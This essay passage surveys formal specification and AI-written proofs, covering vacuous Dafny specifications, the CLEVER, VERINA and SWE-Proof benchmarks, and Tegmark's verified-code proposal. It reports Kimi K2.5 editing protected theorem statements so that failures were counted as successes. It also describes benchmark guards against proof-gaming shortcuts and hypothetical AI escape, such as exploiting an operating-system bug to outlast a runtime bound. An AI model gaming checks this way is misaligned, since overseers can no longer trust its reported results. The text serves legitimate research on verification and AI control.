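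Two months later, the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez defended the joke in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026). Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program for managing coding agents. OpenAI says an agent can rebuild Symphony from its specification. Gonzalez shows that much of this specification is effectively code, since it lists database fields one by one, gives formulas for delays, and contains whole procedures in pseudocode. She concludes that anyone who makes a document precise enough to generate a working program reliably must turn it into code or something very similar.

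Gonzalez also had Claude Code write a Haskell version from the specification. The program had several bugs, and even after fixes it created a blank repository and made no progress on a sample task. More detail might help, but Gonzalez objects that the specification is already a sixth as long as the program it describes. She adds that few implementations of the data format YAML fully follow its specification, even though it is very detailed and YAML has its own test suite.

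These failures are weaker evidence that the specifications lacked detail than they look, because an agent can break a clear rule. People can tell that a YAML implementation is wrong only because the specification defines the correct behavior. Verification needs a document good enough to judge programs, even if agents can't reliably produce correct programs from it. One sixth is still a considerable saving if the document determines what the program should do.

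In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Wayne objects to the joke itself. He argues that a specification corresponds to a set of acceptable programs and code is one member of that set, so the two differ as long as the set has other members. For example, a client's request for a tool that converts miles to kilometres leaves open the programming language, the appearance and whether a mile is 1.6 or 1.609 kilometres. If the client would be happy with any reasonable choice, the specification is sufficient despite these omissions.

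Wayne is right about the difference, and it remains even when a specification is complete. The two-line specification for sorting allows only one function, but infinitely many programs compute it. How long a specification has to be depends instead on how many details somebody cares about and how arbitrary those details are.

Wayne's leftpad article gives the contrived example of a function that adds two numbers, except that it subtracts if they are 12,976 and 14,867. If the exception is a mistake, the specification is still x + y and the program is longer than it should be. If a customer asked for the exception, the specification has to include it too. Symphony's document has many requirements like this. After a failure, for example, the program must wait 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, up to a default limit of five minutes. If those exact delays matter, the formula in the code is about the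 shortest way to specify them. The counting argument applies here on a small scale, because arbitrary choices take up as much room in a specification as in a program.

Mayer's claim is therefore most plausible for functions with a simple purpose but a complicated fast algorithm, such as sorting and matrix multiplication, and least plausible for software made up largely of special cases.

A short specification doesn't guarantee an easy proof either. In a forum thread Gonzalez started under the same name, one programmer noted that checking that a number is prime is easier than generating a prime. Another replied that checking an algorithm, rather than a single output, is not necessarily easier than writing it.

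### Short specifications that are wrong

Length is a poor guide to a specification's quality. Deleting a postcondition always makes a specification shorter, and every program satisfies the shortest one in Dafny, `ensures true`. A short specification can also be wrong because of a single symbol. If the first line of the sorting specification had `<` instead of `<=`, no program could satisfy the specification for the list 1, 1.

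Mistakes about a program's purpose are harder to find. Programmers often use left-padding to line up text in columns, but the verified versions count characters. A computer can store the é in "café" as two characters, an e and an accent, that take up one position on the screen, so the word has a length of five but a width of four. A program that pads it to a length of five satisfies all three properties but adds no spaces, which leaves the column out of line by one space.

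Writing the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of these changes related to mistakes in the algorithms or the design, and the team made the rest to simplify the proof. But a proof can expose only conflicts between formal descriptions. Klein and colleagues write that a proof can't show they built the right system, because people's idea of the right system isn't formal.

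Mayer gives an example in which even a correctly worded specification does not guarantee safety. Suppose that no AI could take over the world within a day, and that a verifier proves that a program always stops within one day. This specification is about as short as a useful one can be. But the running program might exploit a bug in Linux, the underlying operating system, and rewrite itself into a program that never stops. The theorem would still be true of the original program on the idealised machine in the proof, but the rewritten program would keep running on the real computer.

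## When a model writes the specification as well

Language models can now write a program, its specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. Dafny or Lean checks the proof and rejects it if it is invalid. But if only the model has stated what the program should do, the specification itself may be wrong, and a program that meets a wrong specification still passes verification.

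### Three verified adders that don't add

Dafny accepts all three of these programs:

```
method AddA(x: nat, y: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r >= 0
{ r := 7; }

method AddB(x: int, y: int) returns (r: int)
  requires x < y && y < x
  ensures r == x + y
{ r := 7; }

method AddC(x: int, y: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == x - y
{ r := x - y; }
```

`AddA` always returns 7. The type `nat` contains only the whole numbers from 0 upwards, so the postcondition holds for any result. `AddB` has the right postcondition, but no two numbers satisfy its precondition. A postcondition only has to hold for inputs that satisfy the precondition, so the claim is vacuously true and the proof succeeds. The author of `AddC` copied the postcondition from the code, so the proof shows only that the code subtracts.

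Anyone who tries to call `AddB` will notice the problem, because Dafny requires callers to prove its precondition, which is impossible. Users will notice the problem with `AddC` only if they compare its postcondition with what addition should give.

Real specifications have the same faults in less obvious forms. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a task from FVAPPS, an older benchmark for which a language model wrote the specifications. The program must find the lowest cost of winning every vote in an election where some people vote for free once enough others do. The specification requires the cost to be non-negative, at most the price of buying every vote, and 0 if everybody votes for free from the start. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it. The first requirement is empty in the same way as `AddA`'s, because the result is a natural number and can't be negative.

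### How benchmarks guard against empty proofs

The simplest protection is to give the model a specification and stop it from changing the text. In the vericoding benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues block the replacement of a postcondition with `ensures true`. They also reject `assume(false)`, which makes Dafny accept a falsehood from which anything can be proved, and `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Such precautions are necessary. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that the model Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of a file that it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes until the team's software began restoring the original text.

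A locked specification can still be poor. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from a different language. Models had produced many of these translations.

One of the benchmark's better specifications is for binary addition. It converts bits to numbers with a function like `Value` and requires the output's number to equal the sum of the inputs' numbers. This covers lists of any length and has no modulus, so a proof would establish the general theorem that the learned adder's proof did not. Several functions satisfy the specification, because `[1]` and `[1, 0]` (units bit first) both represent the number 1, but all of them add correctly. The task is one of 62 on large numbers. In Dafny, 48% of these tasks were solved by at least one of nine models, compared with 13%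 in Lean and 5% in Verus.

CLEVER also tests whether models can write specifications. It has 161 Lean tasks, each with a human-written reference specification, adapted from a set of Python exercises. A model reads an English description, writes its own specification and must prove it equivalent to the reference. The model must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference, so writing a trivial specification would not help.

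Thakur and colleagues worried that models would copy the reference. One task asks whether a list reads the same in both directions and has a sum of at most w. When the specification gave this condition as a single expression that Lean could run, GPT-4o used the same expression as the program, and the proof needed little more than unfolding the definitions. CLEVER therefore states its specifications in forms that Lean can't simply evaluate. For the Fibonacci numbers, it defines a relation F(n, r), meaning that r is the nth number, by these rules:

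- F(0, 0) and F(1, 1) hold.
- If F(n, a) and F(n + 1, b) hold, then F(n + 2, a + b) holds.

This prevents copying, but a reader can still see from the last rule how to calculate the next number. Likewise, CLEVER's reference for adding two integers requires `res - x - y = 0`, and moving `x` and `y` to the other side gives the program. For MD5, a procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint, the definition is the computation itself. Lean also had no library for MD5, so Thakur and colleagues left that task out.

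*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) checks the specifications that models write differently. The benchmark has 189 Lean tasks, each with a reference specification and a set of right and wrong examples. An automatic prover first tries to establish how the model's specification relates to the reference. It usually can't, so the benchmark then uses the examples to judge the specification.

One task is to remove the element at position k from a list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the correct result is [1, 2, 4, 5]. A good postcondition must accept this result and reject [1, 2, 4], which is too short, and [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4], which each contain one wrong value. Other examples test the precondition. A precondition that requires k to be less than 4 excludes the valid position 4, and one that allows k = 5 accepts a position that does not exist. A typical task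 has five correct examples and 12 incorrect ones. Examples like these would expose both `AddA` and `AddB`, but a specification that passes them may still be wrong on other inputs.

### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, models were much better at writing programs than at proving them correct. Sosso and colleagues repeated the CLEVER tests with newer models, and in a preliminary experiment they also tried the proofs in VERINA. Each figure in the table is the best result for that measure, and those in one row can come from different models:

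| Benchmark and test | Program passes tests | Specification matches reference | Program proved correct | All steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, Thakur and colleagues | 83% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 0.6% |
| VERINA, Ye and colleagues | 72.6% | 52.3% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues | Not reported | 41.6% | 65.2% | 36.6% |
| VERINA, Sosso and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | 87% | Not tested |

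The benchmarks' specification scores are not comparable, because CLEVER requires a proof of equivalence and VERINA mostly relies on examples. VERINA's 4.9% proof score is for general-purpose models given one attempt. A specialised prover reached 11.2%, and repeated corrections using Lean's error messages raised the best score to 20.1%. The 87% is for a system built on Claude Opus 4.5 that could search for lemmas and use Lean's feedback. That figure covers 183 tasks because the team left out six that had errors.

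Some of the improvement on CLEVER comes from time and tools. The original test gave a model ten minutes per task, while Sosso and colleagues allowed at least an hour. But the increase from one complete success to 59 is too large for the extra time alone to explain.

### Half of the references were wrong

The newer models would have scored higher on CLEVER if its references had been correct. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references and sent their findings to CLEVER's authors, who accepted all of them.

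Of the 80 errors, 48 were slips in writing Lean, and in another 21 cases the author had misread the description. A common Lean slip was to write "and" where the specification needed "if … then". For example, to require every value in a list to be positive, the specification should say "for every i, if i is a position in the list, then the value there is positive". With "and" instead, it also requires every number i to be a position in the list. No finite list satisfies that, so no program can meet the specification.

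Proving programs correct revealed only about half of the faulty references. In 34 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that provably met a specification with a known mistake. This happened most often when the mistake made the specification too weak. Lean correctly accepted these proofs because each program met its specification.

The equivalence test has a gap of its own. Write P(f, x) if program f meets one specification on input x, and Q(f, x) if it meets the other. CLEVER asks for a proof that

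for every f: (P(f, x) for all x) if and only if (Q(f, x) for all x).

If no program can meet P on every input and none can meet Q on every input, both sides of the equivalence are false for every f, so the equivalence holds even if one specification is about sorting and the other about prime numbers. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring P and Q to agree on each input separately, or requiring a program that meets each specification.

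Four tasks were impossible for other reasons. One of them, which also had a faulty reference, asks for the nth prime number in the Fibonacci sequence. A program can search for it, but nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such primes, so nobody can prove that the search always ends.

In 13 tasks, the reference was sound but the models had understood the English differently. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of "remove duplicates" applied to 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean keeping one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or removing every number that occurs more than once (1, 3, 4). Asking Claude for several readings of each of the 105 tasks still unmatched hardly helped, as only 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote were equivalent to the reference.

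If we count every specification that is a reasonable reading of the English, Claude's success rate rises from 41.6% to 98.8%. The higher figure is less certain because the models themselves judged what was reasonable, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements. It suggests that models had become more reliable at writing these small specifications than the benchmark's method of marking them.

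### Ways to check a specification

Lahiri (2024) points out in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm can establish that a specification matches what a person wants, because the person's intent is informal and the specification is formal. We can only compare the specification with other evidence of that intent.

The easiest way to test a specification is to check it against known answers. Knowing that 10 is a right answer for 7 + 3 and 4 is a wrong one is enough to expose all three faulty adders, because `AddA`'s postcondition accepts both answers, `AddB`'s precondition excludes the input, and `AddC`'s postcondition rejects 10. However, the postcondition `r == 10` would pass this test even though it is wrong for inputs with a different sum.

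Lahiri scores specifications by the right answers they accept and the altered answers they reject. A model wrote one specification in Dafny for a function that lists the elements two arrays share. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays, with no repeats. Experts had labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. The specification should have said that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both arrays. The altered answers have to resemble mistakes that people and models make, and choosing them well is difficult.

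A learned program's training examples provide known answers for checking a specification. Running the specification on them would reveal any disagreement between the two, but not a misunderstanding that affected both, such as an unwanted ten-bit limit.

This kind of check requires a specification that a computer can evaluate on a given input and output. *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) recommends writing specifications that can serve as test oracles, then comparing them with the recorded behaviour of a running system. A disagreement may reveal a mistake in either the specification or the system. An oracle need not give away the program, because it only judges answers produced elsewhere. CLEVER uses specifications that are deliberately hard to evaluate, to prevent copying. This also makes them harder to test, which may be one reason so many mistakes survived.

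Testing a specification against mutants can show whether it is too weak, but not whether it was copied from the program. `AddC`'s postcondition would get a perfect score because it rejects every altered version that gives a different answer for some input.

We can also test a specification by proving consequences that should follow from it. Anyone who tries to prove from `AddC`'s postcondition that swapping the inputs leaves the result unchanged will fail, and will probably notice the minus sign. The same proof would succeed if the postcondition specified the maximum, so the choice of consequences matters. A contradictory specification passes every such check, because anything follows from a contradiction. We should therefore prove that at least one input satisfies the precondition, and that each allowed input has an output that satisfies the postcondition.

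Comparing independently written specifications exposed most of the errors in CLEVER. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, whose verdicts did not affect the final list of errors, together flagged 77 of its 81 entries (80 faulty references and one entry with a faulty helper function). But separate authors can make the same mistake, as programmers often do. On one task, GPT-5.4 repeated the reference's error in its own specification, and Lean confirmed that the two were equivalent.

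Finally, a person can read the specification. CLEVER's annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each one and 15 minutes reviewing each other's, and half still had errors. TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, asks people easier questions. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular answer is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, the result shouldn't contain repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small, and TiCoder can't reveal a misunderstanding that all the candidates share, because it only asks about cases on which they differ.

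### Specifications for real bug reports

These benchmarks use short exercises. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tried the same approach on 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects and combined most of these checks.

One report concerned a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram. The library calculated the limits of the plot from a simplified set of points and missed some of the outer ones. The specification requires a rectangle that contains every point and has at least one point on each edge. Without the second requirement, a rectangle that is much too large would pass.

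Ma and colleagues verify a version of the corrected function rather than the whole library. They write this version in a language that a verifier can handle, and describe the functions it calls with axioms, which the proof assumes. A false axiom could make the proof worthless, so they test each axiom on the real function with random and hand-picked inputs. The old, faulty code must fail verification, and so must most mutants of the new code. Language models then search for wrong programs that the specification accepts and for correct behaviour that it rejects. The team also compares a Python version of the verified function with the repaired library on at least 100,000 inputs. In some cases a model has to write this Python version, and Ma and colleagues consider that the weakest part of their guarantee.

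Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.0% of the bugs without a specification and 95.1% when it received a correct one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and most of the others covered only part of the required behaviour. The audit failure rate was 92% for specifications from failed repairs and 51% for those from successful ones. Both rates are above the overall failure rate of 44%, so the team presumably counted them on a different set or by a stricter standard.

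The gain from 85% to 95% also needs careful interpretation, because the process that produced the correct specifications had access to the known repair and the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues checked that a specification did not reveal the repair, but it could still answer questions that the bug report left open. The result shows how much a correct specification helps a model, but someone had to solve the problem before these specifications could be written. Mayer's question about the adder therefore applies to these repairs as well.

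The experiment also showed what tests miss. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every hidden test still failed on some other input.

### What Tegmark's 96% measures

In his 2025 talk at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, Tegmark proposed that people use their most powerful neural networks to learn new algorithms and export them as verified code, instead of deploying the networks themselves. He conjectured that the exportable share of a network's knowledge grows with its intelligence, so the most capable systems would be best at turning themselves into software we can trust. Two years earlier, he had planned for a separate AI neuroscientist to do this conversion from outside the network.

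He supported the proposal by citing the rise from 68% to 96% in automatic verification. In those tests, the models received 782 Dafny programs that already had specifications, and had to add the hints the verifier needs, such as loop invariants. They did not write the specifications or extract anything from a trained network. The programs came from earlier benchmarks and public code.

Tegmark also gave the vericoding success rates, 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, and said that in this work "humans just write the spec". That describes his plan better than it describes the benchmark, in which models translated many of the specifications from other languages and wrote some from English descriptions. Like the 96%, these rates count a task as solved if any of the models solved it. The best single model solved 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean.

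As an example of the future, he described a rocket flying to the space station. If a scientist found a new algorithm for flying it, he said, we would ask for the code and verify it rather than send the scientist along to steer. To verify the code, somebody would have to specify what counts as a safe flight, with a model of the rocket and its surroundings. Higher success rates at writing proofs do not make that specification easier to write.

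### How much is formal verification worth?

In his October 2024 talk, Hatfield-Dodds objected to plans like Tegmark's. He said he likes formal verification and wants it to be part of safety research, but that its supporters claim too much for it. Tegmark, for example, had suggested in 2023 that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, much as selling a drug without limits on its side effects is.

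One of Hatfield-Dodds's reasons is that even a small language model has billions of weights, far too many for current proof tools. He thinks that simplifying the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would make the conclusions irrelevant. Tegmark can accept this, since he wants to verify extracted code rather than the weights.

The objection about the physical world is harder for him to answer. To prove that a system is safe, its developers need a model of the world as well as a definition of safety, and must then convince others that the model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, and would rather ask directly what could go wrong. He cites a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof that each sequence is harmless to people. Biologists don't know what much of the human genome does, so he considers such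 a proof far out of reach.

His remaining argument is about competition. He welcomes verified software where it works, but expects machine learning to stay ahead at the tasks it does best, so people will use the networks and face their risks. He also does not think that limiting AI to tools would last, because somebody could ask a tool which action to take next, carry out the answer automatically and repeat this in a loop, which amounts to an agent.

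Tegmark's conjecture contradicts the first part of this argument. If nearly everything a network has learned can be converted into ordinary code, verified software need not fall behind. So far there is little evidence for either side. Models have become much better at writing short programs and proving them correct, but nobody has converted a capable language model into readable code of similar ability.

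One can also take a position between these and value proofs without expecting them to make an AI system safe. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but attackers can still exploit differences between the specification and the world. These include side channels, which are physical effects that the specification leaves out. For example, a password checker may always give the right answer but take slightly longer when more of the first letters are correct. Someone who measures the delay can then guess the password letter by letter, and a proof about the answers alone does not rule this out.

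On this view, formal verification is one layer of defence among several, and it best suits components with a clear purpose, such as encryption and the software that controls remote access to computers. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers could secure far more of this infrastructure than they can today, which might also slow down an AI system that tried to spread. Another proposal is to let an untrusted AI affect the world only through programs it has proved to meet specifications set by people. Neither use requires anyone to define human values or prove that the AI itself is correct, but people would still have to write the specifications and decide which physical effects to include in them.
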